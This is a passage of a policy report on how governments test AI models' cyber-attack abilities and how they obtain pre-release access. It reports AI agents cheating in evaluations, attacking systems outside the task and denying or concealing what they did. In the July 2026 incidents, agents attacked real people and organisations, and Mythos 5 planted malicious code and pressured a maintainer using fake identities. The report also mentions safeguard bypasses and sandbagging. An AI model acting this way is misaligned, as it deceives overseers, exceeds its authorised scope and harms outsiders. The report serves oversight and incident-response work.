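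In July 2026, the British and American testing bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models. The two closed models that finished most often had done so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

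The agencies also asked Kimi K3 to build a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, concludes from the range result that autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended company network is no longer confined to a few closed models. One completion, if genuine, is enough to support that claim, which is only that the capability exists, but it would not show that Kimi K3 can do this reliably.

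The number of steps completed gives a better idea of how far open-weight models trail. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 completed by Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier, in February 2026. That fits UK AISI's separate estimate, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. Operators can use this lag to prepare, but UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

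### What ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to give a precise estimate of its true success rate, the share it would finish over thousands of attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, only about 2.5% of ten-attempt tests would produce three or more successes, and three or fewer would be equally rare if the true rate were 65%.

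The calculation is simpler when every attempt fails. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The interval's upper end is the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

A model that fails ten times out of ten could therefore still have a true success rate of up to about 31%. The same method gives these intervals for the published results on The Last Ones:

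| Model | Reported | Completions | Average steps, where reported | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | about 22 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 0.3% to 45% |
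| Claude Opus 5, early version | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | – | 44% to 97% |

Most of these intervals overlap, so a ranking by completions alone is unreliable. For example, the two versions of Mythos Preview finished 3 and 6 attempts, out of twenty in total. If they were equally capable, chance would split nine completions at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, though UK AISI had other evidence, including the first completions of Cooling Tower.

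Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one. One genuine success proves that a model can finish the range, but ten failures do not rule out a success rate that would be very useful to an attacker. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. An attacker who used that model against 100 similar networks would still expect to take over about ten of them.

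By the same standard, testers would need 72 attempts without a success to rule out a success rate above 5%, and 368 to rule out a rate above 1%. At $85 an attempt, the 368 attempts would cost about $31,000 in tokens, which a government can afford. Checking the transcripts would probably be the larger burden. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and an attempt can run to 100 million tokens.

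Testers need to try a model on more networks to learn how it copes with networks in general. More attempts at The Last Ones would show more precisely how often the model can finish that range, but the range has only one layout and one set of weaknesses. A model might fail every time because of a single step that most real networks would never require.

### Larger tests: AgentCyberRange and Frenos

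Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have built a test with more networks. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, plus 15 real web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities. The researchers published the test openly, so others can repeat it.

The Fudan test covers two stages of an attack. In the web applications, the AI system starts from outside and must find and exploit weaknesses in a public-facing service. In the company networks, it starts with a foothold and tries to take control of other machines. UK AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained access, so they leave out the first stage.

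Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems with the same instructions and budgets. GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, did best, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. The network figure measures something different from GPT-5.5's similar rate of 2 or 3 completions in 10 on The Last Ones. UK AISI counted how often the model finished an entire attack, while Liu and colleagues counted the share of many separate tasks it solved. They describe the systems as still far from fully compromising the networks.

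The researchers also varied how much information they gave the AI systems at the start. GPT-5.5 solved 31.7% of the network tasks when given only an entry point, and 46.3% when given more concrete hints about the network and its flaws. On the web tasks, hints roughly doubled its score, to 33.0%. Finding the weaknesses was therefore part of the difficulty, and an attacker who already knows the target could help an AI agent find them.

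The systems performed inconsistently across repeated runs and often failed partway through a chain of steps. But they also found flaws that the researchers had not planted, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, an image-generation program. A score that counts only planted flaws would not measure this ability.

In October 2026, the vendor Frenos published a much larger study, with 16,980 tests of attack plans rather than actual attacks. If the tests were independent, the margin of error on a success rate would be less than one percentage point, far smaller than with ten range attempts. But that precision applies only to how well models write plans. A plan can look sound to a grader and fail at the first machine that behaves unexpectedly. Claude made this sort of mistake in the 2025 espionage campaign when it falsely claimed to have working credentials.

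Another reason for caution is that Frenos is a vendor, and alarming findings about AI attacks can bring it customers. The results may still be right, and an operator could use them to decide which kinds of plan to test live, then have an independent team try those plans in a range.

### Models that take shortcuts

A completed attempt is a valid result only if the agent carried out the attack that the testers designed. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems that were not the target or probed the testing software for the answer.

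To detect cheating, UK AISI used another language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions, then checked that monitor against cheating cases that people had identified. The monitor can miss cases, so its cheating rates are lower bounds. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and it thinks developers' training methods have a large influence.

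The models did not consistently admit to cheating when UK AISI asked about their behaviour, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then went ahead.

One evaluation was impossible to solve because the testers had misconfigured it. The agent kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. If the agent had got the answer this way, a score based only on the answer would have counted the impossible task as solved. In a later range exercise, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

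UK AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated its published results. It expects checking for cheating to become harder as models improve.

The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change their estimate of a model's capability. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted cheating attempts as failures. When it counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, which is outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

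Neither way of counting suits every purpose. An agent that gets the answer out of the testing software has not shown that it can cross a company's network. But it may have exploited a real weakness that it found, and a criminal would not be bound by the test's rules. Testers who mark such an attempt as a failure should still record what the agent broke into.

### From the range to a real plant

Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The test lacked several things that protect a real plant, and their effects are hard to measure, so the result does not imply that an attacker with the model would succeed in about 30% of attacks on power stations.

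The most obvious omission is a defender. UK AISI's ranges had no security staff or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. An agent could therefore finish a range using methods that would get it caught on a defended network. In March 2026 the NCSC observed that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, which *Sovereign by necessity?* describes as a useful near-term advantage for defenders.

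Tests with some defences support the NCSC's view. Some of the networks Liu and colleagues built contained decoys and protective software. The AI systems sometimes altered their attacks to get past the software, but they also set off decoys and left warning signs. Irregular, a company that tests AI models commercially, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular found a sharp increase in overall cyber capability, but the model scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Models may be improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden.

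How much this reassures an operator depends on its defences. A large bank's network, which staff watch day and night, is very different from The Last Ones. A small water company may have nobody watching overnight and known flaws left unfixed for years. UK AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, and such a water company's office network could well fit that description.

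Plant equipment varies more than office networks do. Cooling Tower represents one industrial system, but real plants differ in their controllers, physical processes and decades of changes by engineers. Thapa and colleagues argue that attackers need to know these details. The Fudan results support this, although they come from company networks, because GPT-5.5 did much better when the researchers told it more about the target. An agent might therefore do better against a real plant than its range score suggests if it has stolen engineering drawings, and much worse if it doesn't.

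An agent can also take control of a machine without causing physical harm. Many plants have a separate safety system that shuts down a process when a reading passes a dangerous limit. For example, an agent might succeed in raising the chlorine target on a water plant's controller, but an independent sensor could then close the dosing valve and keep the water safe to drink. Testing more AI models will not show whether the valve would close, because that depends on the plant.

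In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI disabled the safeguards on the closed US models. The public versions have safeguards switched on, so an ordinary user would get less help from those models than the range results suggest. This is not true of Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not block the attacks.

Safeguards on closed models do not fully prevent misuse either. Digital Watch reports that UK AISI experts testing GPT-5.5's safeguards found a single method that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

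Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence, describes an argument sceptics make that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating benchmark scores as forecasts of damage. It is weaker evidence that the models lack the skill, because safeguards, defenders and a shortage of interested attackers could each explain the absence of a catastrophe. An open-weight model with the same ability would remove the protection that safeguards provide.

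### Why a weak result may understate a model's ability

The differences described so far mostly make a range easier to attack than a real system. Other features of the tests can make a model look less capable than it is.

The token budget is one of them. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens and expects a larger budget to produce better results. A criminal group that expects a large ransom could afford far more than $85 per attempt. It could also run many attempts at once and keep the best one, whereas an average over ten attempts includes every failure.

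Test results also depend on the tools around the model. In its tests of narrow cyber tasks, UK AISI deliberately uses a simple agent and a budget of only 2.5 million tokens, which makes models from different years comparable but understates what they can do. AISI did not look for the prompts and settings that would get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested before Kimi K3. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that the institute may generally underestimate the upper limit of models' abilities.

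Even when an agent clearly stalls, the cause can be hard to identify. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stopped making progress. UK AISI could not tell from the record of steps whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to defenders because a human attacker could keep an agent on plan with occasional instructions, but would need expertise to supply a missing skill.

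A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its December 2025 report, UK AISI found that models could sometimes do this when instructed to, but it had seen no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. Because sandbagging is possible, a surprisingly poor range score is worth comparing with the same model's results on smaller tasks that require similar skills.

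A finding that a model lacks a capability should therefore include the conditions of the test. An accurate summary of the April result on Cooling Tower would have been "This version did not finish Cooling Tower within 100 million tokens and got stuck on the IT steps." Summarizing it as "The model cannot attack industrial systems" would have hidden from operators that the industrial steps remained largely untested.

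Such a finding also goes out of date quickly. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The institute does not know whether the faster pace will last, and it cannot measure the pace well because its longest tasks are now too easy for the best models. A water company that plans its security spending once a year could easily be relying on a test of models two or three generations old.

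## Keeping government tests from harming real systems

To keep its results current, a government has to repeatedly test the newest models, often with their safeguards switched off, by telling them to attack simulated systems. If one of these models can reach the internet, it may attack a real system instead.

Tests are hard to seal completely because testing a closed model usually requires at least a connection to its developer, and agents may also need to download tools. UK AISI gave agents open internet access, partly because a capable human attacker would have it, according to its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, some of the agents used this access against people unconnected to the test.

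### The British incident of July 2026

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, UK AISI tested seven models over 122 runs with the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity) switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

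In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The code could otherwise have reached anyone who installed the software, possibly including infrastructure operators and their vendors. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though a few actions had limited effects. For example, Mythos 5 briefly had access to an isolated environment where an outsider who was suspicious of the code was testing it, according to a diagram in AISI's technical report that Simon Willison describes on his blog (Willison (2026)).

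Mythos 5 acted outside the test's limits in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the out-of-bounds actions belonged to one sustained effort, and one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had begun on 25 July. During the 34.5 hours covered by the diagram that Willison describes, an outsider publicly warned that the code was malware and the agent posted a denial. AISI found out late because it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and its general security monitoring picked up the traffic only after the fact.

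AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after the alert. Before that, it had notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and began investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI.

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own choices. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents also broke the rules when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. AISI says it did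 not anticipate how far the deception would go, but it could have foreseen that an agent might leave the range, because its own work on cheating had already found models attacking systems outside their task.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and a review of how it designs tests. On 1 October it announced that it had made the changes with the NCSC's support and could resume most evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this the first phase of the work.

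### Similar incidents at developers

In July 2026, before the British incident, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and compromised accounts on other online services. OpenAI had meant to contain those agents, whereas UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the testing company Irregular had supplied the environment, which should have been sealed. The prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. OpenAI disclosed a similar case, also in an Irregular environment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website. OpenAI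 says the model believed the site was part of the simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*.

Anthropic found one incident per 47,000 runs, while UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run out of 12. The two rates measure different things because Anthropic counted access its models gained, while AISI also counted failed attempts. All of AISI's runs had internet access, and most of Anthropic's presumably did not.

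The three Claude models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 identified its targets as real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then went back to treating the target as simulated. Only the newest, an internal prototype, stopped by itself, and according to Help Net Security, even it went further than Anthropic would have wanted. Testers therefore can't count on an agent to notice that a test has gone wrong and end it.

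### The American incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance on handling such incidents. Its title is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, and it appears under that date in NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*. The ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, a description that also fits a government test programme. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their five stages:

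| Stage | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limits what agents can reach, assesses the risk and rehearses its response |
| Detect | Monitors the agents and the network, and tests the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Stops the agents involved, pauses similar ones and preserves evidence |
| Recover | Confirms that containment works before restarting |
| Report | Informs affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

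The practices cover control incidents, which the agencies define as cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits set for it. The agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it, so the definition excludes such cases. They also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

After an incident, the organisation should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. It should also make any legally required reports, including to CISA and law enforcement. The agencies ask for voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA. These should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since a list of compromised systems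 would not explain the failure. Finally, the organisation should share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices are written for the organisations running the agents and offer little to the agents' victims. By the executive's count, about half of the roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The named victims include Australia's Medicare portal but no power or water company, though several companies remain unnamed. Notice often came late. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm one from May. Mitiga sells security services and benefits from alarm, but the delays are a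 real weakness, and voluntary practices cannot force anyone to give notice sooner.

### What a public tester owes to outsiders

People outside a government test have not agreed to take part and usually do not know it is happening, so the tester owes them several precautions, starting with written authorisation. A senior official should sign a document that names the models, the safeguards removed, the outside connections allowed and the risk accepted. Under the American practices, a test similarly starts or restarts only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The approval should lapse when the tester adds a more capable model, so that nobody repeats AISI's mistake of relying on a judgement about weaker models. Legally and morally, an official can permit attacks only on systems that the government owns or whose owner has agreed.

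The test network should be isolated from live services, and agents should be able to reach only a few approved addresses, since testers can copy most tools in beforehand. Someone other than the range's builders should check the isolation before a run, because Anthropic's tests went wrong after people wrongly assumed the environment was offline. On ranges with industrial equipment, an agent's commands should never be able to reach equipment that is serving customers, because the agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised use of physical actuators, such as devices that open valves.

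Instructing the agent is worthwhile but can't replace isolation. AISI later recreated the July situation and repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model attacked just as often.

A named person should be on duty throughout the test, with the authority to stop it without asking the research team. That person needs live monitoring to know when to stop it. But participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures could unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It therefore makes sense for software to stop the agents automatically and for the duty officer to decide whether they may restart. The programme should also publish a contact who can be reached at all hours,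 because the outsider who spotted the malware in July had no obvious way of knowing that a government test was behind it.

If a test agent does reach a real system, the tester should notify the system's owner immediately, even before establishing the cause. If the operator quickly learns that the intruder was a test agent and that the tester has stopped it, the operator might avoid a precautionary shutdown like Colonial Pipeline's.

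An outside review matters because the people who know most about an incident also have the most at stake in the explanation. AISI and Anthropic both published analyses of the July incident on 23 October, but AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model. AISI also depends on voluntary agreements with developers for its access. In August, AISI said it intended METR to review the incident independently and that the two organisations were still working out the scope. Such a review is worth little unless the reviewer has the full logs and can publish conclusions that the tester dislikes.

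Public disclosure lets other testers correct the same mistakes. AISI published a technical report with its announcement one week after the alert, much faster than most of the developers' disclosures TechRadar lists. A public account can leave out victims' names and anything that would help someone repeat the attack.

### Whether to pause the tests

The strongest reason to pause is that outsiders bear the risk. In July they were protected largely by their own caution, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. Developers have also paused work. In August OpenAI suspended internal activities with its Astra model that did not yet meet stronger security requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* quotes John Strand, who owns a security company, arguing that developers can't be trusted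 to police themselves. His argument is also a reason to avoid a long pause in government testing, which would leave developers as the main judges of their own models.

Pausing also delays the discovery of dangerous behaviour. After the July incident, Anthropic repeatedly restarted Mythos 5 from a point in the test record, and the model launched the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. An operator choosing an agent to work on its network would want to know about a difference that large. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but an operator can't check that claim for itself.

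However, a limited group of approved US organisations already had access to Mythos 5 by the end of June, before the July test revealed the behaviour. The finding came too late to inform the decision to give them access, but it could still affect a wider release.

Testers can learn much of this without using the open internet. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations could mislead if a model behaves better when it believes its target is real. Anthropic's prototype, for example, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. This is less of a concern with Mythos 5, which attacked just as often when AISI told it that the target was real.

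A government therefore has good reason to suspend tests that need open internet access until its isolation and monitoring are working, while continuing to test new models against simulated outsiders. It will miss some behaviour because testers can only simulate the outsiders they think of. Before July, AISI had not expected an agent to target a software maintainer, so it would have had little reason to include a simulated one in a test range.

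## Government access to AI models before release

A government can test a closed AI model before release only if the developer grants access, and no US federal or British law requires developers to do so. Both governments therefore rely on agreements with developers. Early access gives officials time to prepare. For example, if they learn a month before release that a model can take over a company network, they can warn operators to fix the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit.

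The main US document is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the government's own computers. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives that speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws. It provided no new money for any of this (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

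### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the order covers access to models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up this process:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. They set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA director decides on designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
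4. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A final clause states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models.

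The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model a covered model. Designation does not require the developer to do anything. The NSA cannot benchmark an unreleased closed model without the developer's help, so a developer can avoid designation before release by declining to help. After release, the NSA could use the model as any customer can, but with the safeguards switched on.

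The 30-day period in the order ends when a developer gives the model to trusted partners, though press reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January. The public might not get it until April or later, because the order sets no length for the partner stage.

The order does not deal with later versions of a model. If a developer keeps training during the 30 days, the NSA's results may be out of date by release. UK AISI's first results for Claude Mythos Preview were out of date within a month.

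### CAISI's agreements with developers

The government already had access to unreleased models through a civilian body, CAISI. In 2024 CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after public release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). These reviews cover cybersecurity, misuse and broader national security risks.

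CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that point. Developers often provide it with versions that have safeguards weakened or removed, which makes them more dangerous than the versions customers use. Despite this experience, section 3 gives CAISI's parent, NIST, only a consulting role in building the new benchmark.

CAISI shares its work with other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST says the taskforce covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, among other subjects. NIST names only the taskforce's founding members. They included the NSA and CISA, which now help run the classified process, and the Energy Department, which is responsible for the electricity sector. The Environmental Protection Agency, which is responsible for water, was not a founding member, and NIST does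 not say whether it has joined since.

In November the Associated Press cited two anonymous former officials who said that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and funding. Neither group has pointed to a finding that anyone changed.

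Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to policy consultant De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. At least one assessment appeared later, a joint British and American report on Kimi K3, but it covered a Chinese model.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The government has classified the benchmark and the threshold. It has not classified the framework itself but has kept it private, Constantin reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The order does not require publication, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework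 under wraps* (2026).

Most of what is known about the US framework comes from leaks. Companies can voluntarily submit closed models, which the government reviews under agreed security terms. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. It also depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, so Chinese developers have little reason to take part. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3. This is a serious gap for infrastructure, because the FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly ran Chinese models.

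OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House's AI framework. The AI Now Institute's *the new secret white house ai rulebook* lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the other companies that would learn the details. Developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), and a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the text. Some in the industry worry that companies that were not briefed will not take part because they know too little about the process, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

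CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished in mid-October, and by early December there was no public sign of the text or of any designated model. Officials met AI companies on 3 December, but the deadlines reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) were for a separate pact, the White House Accord. The NSA may have designated models without announcing it, since the order does not require an announcement.

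### How voluntary the process is

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) reports that the department cited national security and acted under export control rules.

The directive affected Americans too. Anthropic said it had no realistic way to check each user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide, according to *The Captured Exception*, a commentary on the Substack harmoniousdiscourse. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, on the blog thezvi, describes a week in which more than 100 US institutions had regained access to Mythos while the public was still waiting for Fable 5.

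The directive is consistent with the order's wording, because the clause against licensing limits only what agencies can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers they already have under other laws. A developer therefore has no duty to submit a model for review, but it has a strong reason to cooperate because it knows that the government can use export controls against a model that worries officials.

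The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence of government pressure. De Mooy describes a two-week period of restricted access before wider release, and she suspects that developers complied because resisting would have been worse for them. That is plausible, but OpenAI already had a programme that gave trusted defenders early access to its models. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*, which favours the order, describes it as formalising such programmes. A staged release could therefore reflect government pressure, OpenAI's own caution, or both.

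Both episodes happened before the framework existed, so they don't show how the government behaves under it. In October, however, the administration again made a demand without citing a clear legal power. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate AI policy, said that companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Its statement called this a national security obligation but named no penalty for companies that refuse (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

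### The dispute over secrecy

De Mooy accepts that governments have good reason to review powerful models before release, but she objects that developers cannot tell what triggers a review, how long it can last or how to challenge the result. She wants a fixed maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed.

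The order already implies a default to release, because a developer that volunteers a model can stop cooperating. Requiring officials to give written reasons would change more, because it would make it harder for them to keep a model off the market by hinting at export controls.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose access to the American models it tests most often.

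The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order is less clear, since it has several agencies determine the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the director. On either reading, nobody outside the government checks the technical work.

The Federation proposes assigning that check to government-sponsored research centres run by outside institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. The centres could catch errors in the tests but might hesitate to challenge a decision the NSA cared about. The Energy Department's laboratories, ten of which helped found TRAINS, might be better placed because they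 answer to a different department.

The argument for keeping tests secret is strong when applied to the test tasks themselves. If the tasks use unrepaired flaws, publishing them would reveal those flaws to attackers. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and get scores that overstate the models' general ability.

The argument is weaker for the rest of the process. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the maximum length of a review or the number of models reviewed in a year. UK AISI already publishes how many steps its ranges have and how many of them a model completed, while keeping many of the details private.

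A column in Semafor suggests that the government may have little to hide yet, because the evaluation of these models is still at an early stage. If so, secrecy is less useful, and outside experts could help more by finding mistakes while officials can still fix them easily.

### Public thresholds with secret tests

De Mooy proposes a compromise: the government would publish the threshold but keep the test content classified. Export controls on encryption worked this way for decades. The rules stated the key length that triggered them, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

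Key length was an easy threshold to publish because a company could read it off the product's design. For AI, the closest equivalent is the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance:

Training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters (the model's adjustable values) on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act but below the 10²⁶ threshold in an earlier US executive order.

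The developer would know before training whether its model would exceed either threshold, but neither threshold measures how well a model can attack networks. De Mooy treats computation as only a first screen, because a small amount of further training can greatly change what a model can do.

A threshold based on capability would be closer to what worries the government. Suppose the rule covered any model that takes over a simulated company network, without human help, in at least 3 of 10 attempts. Developers would know the rule but not the networks. Chance would then decide many cases:

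| True success rate | Chance of crossing the line in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 30% | 62% |

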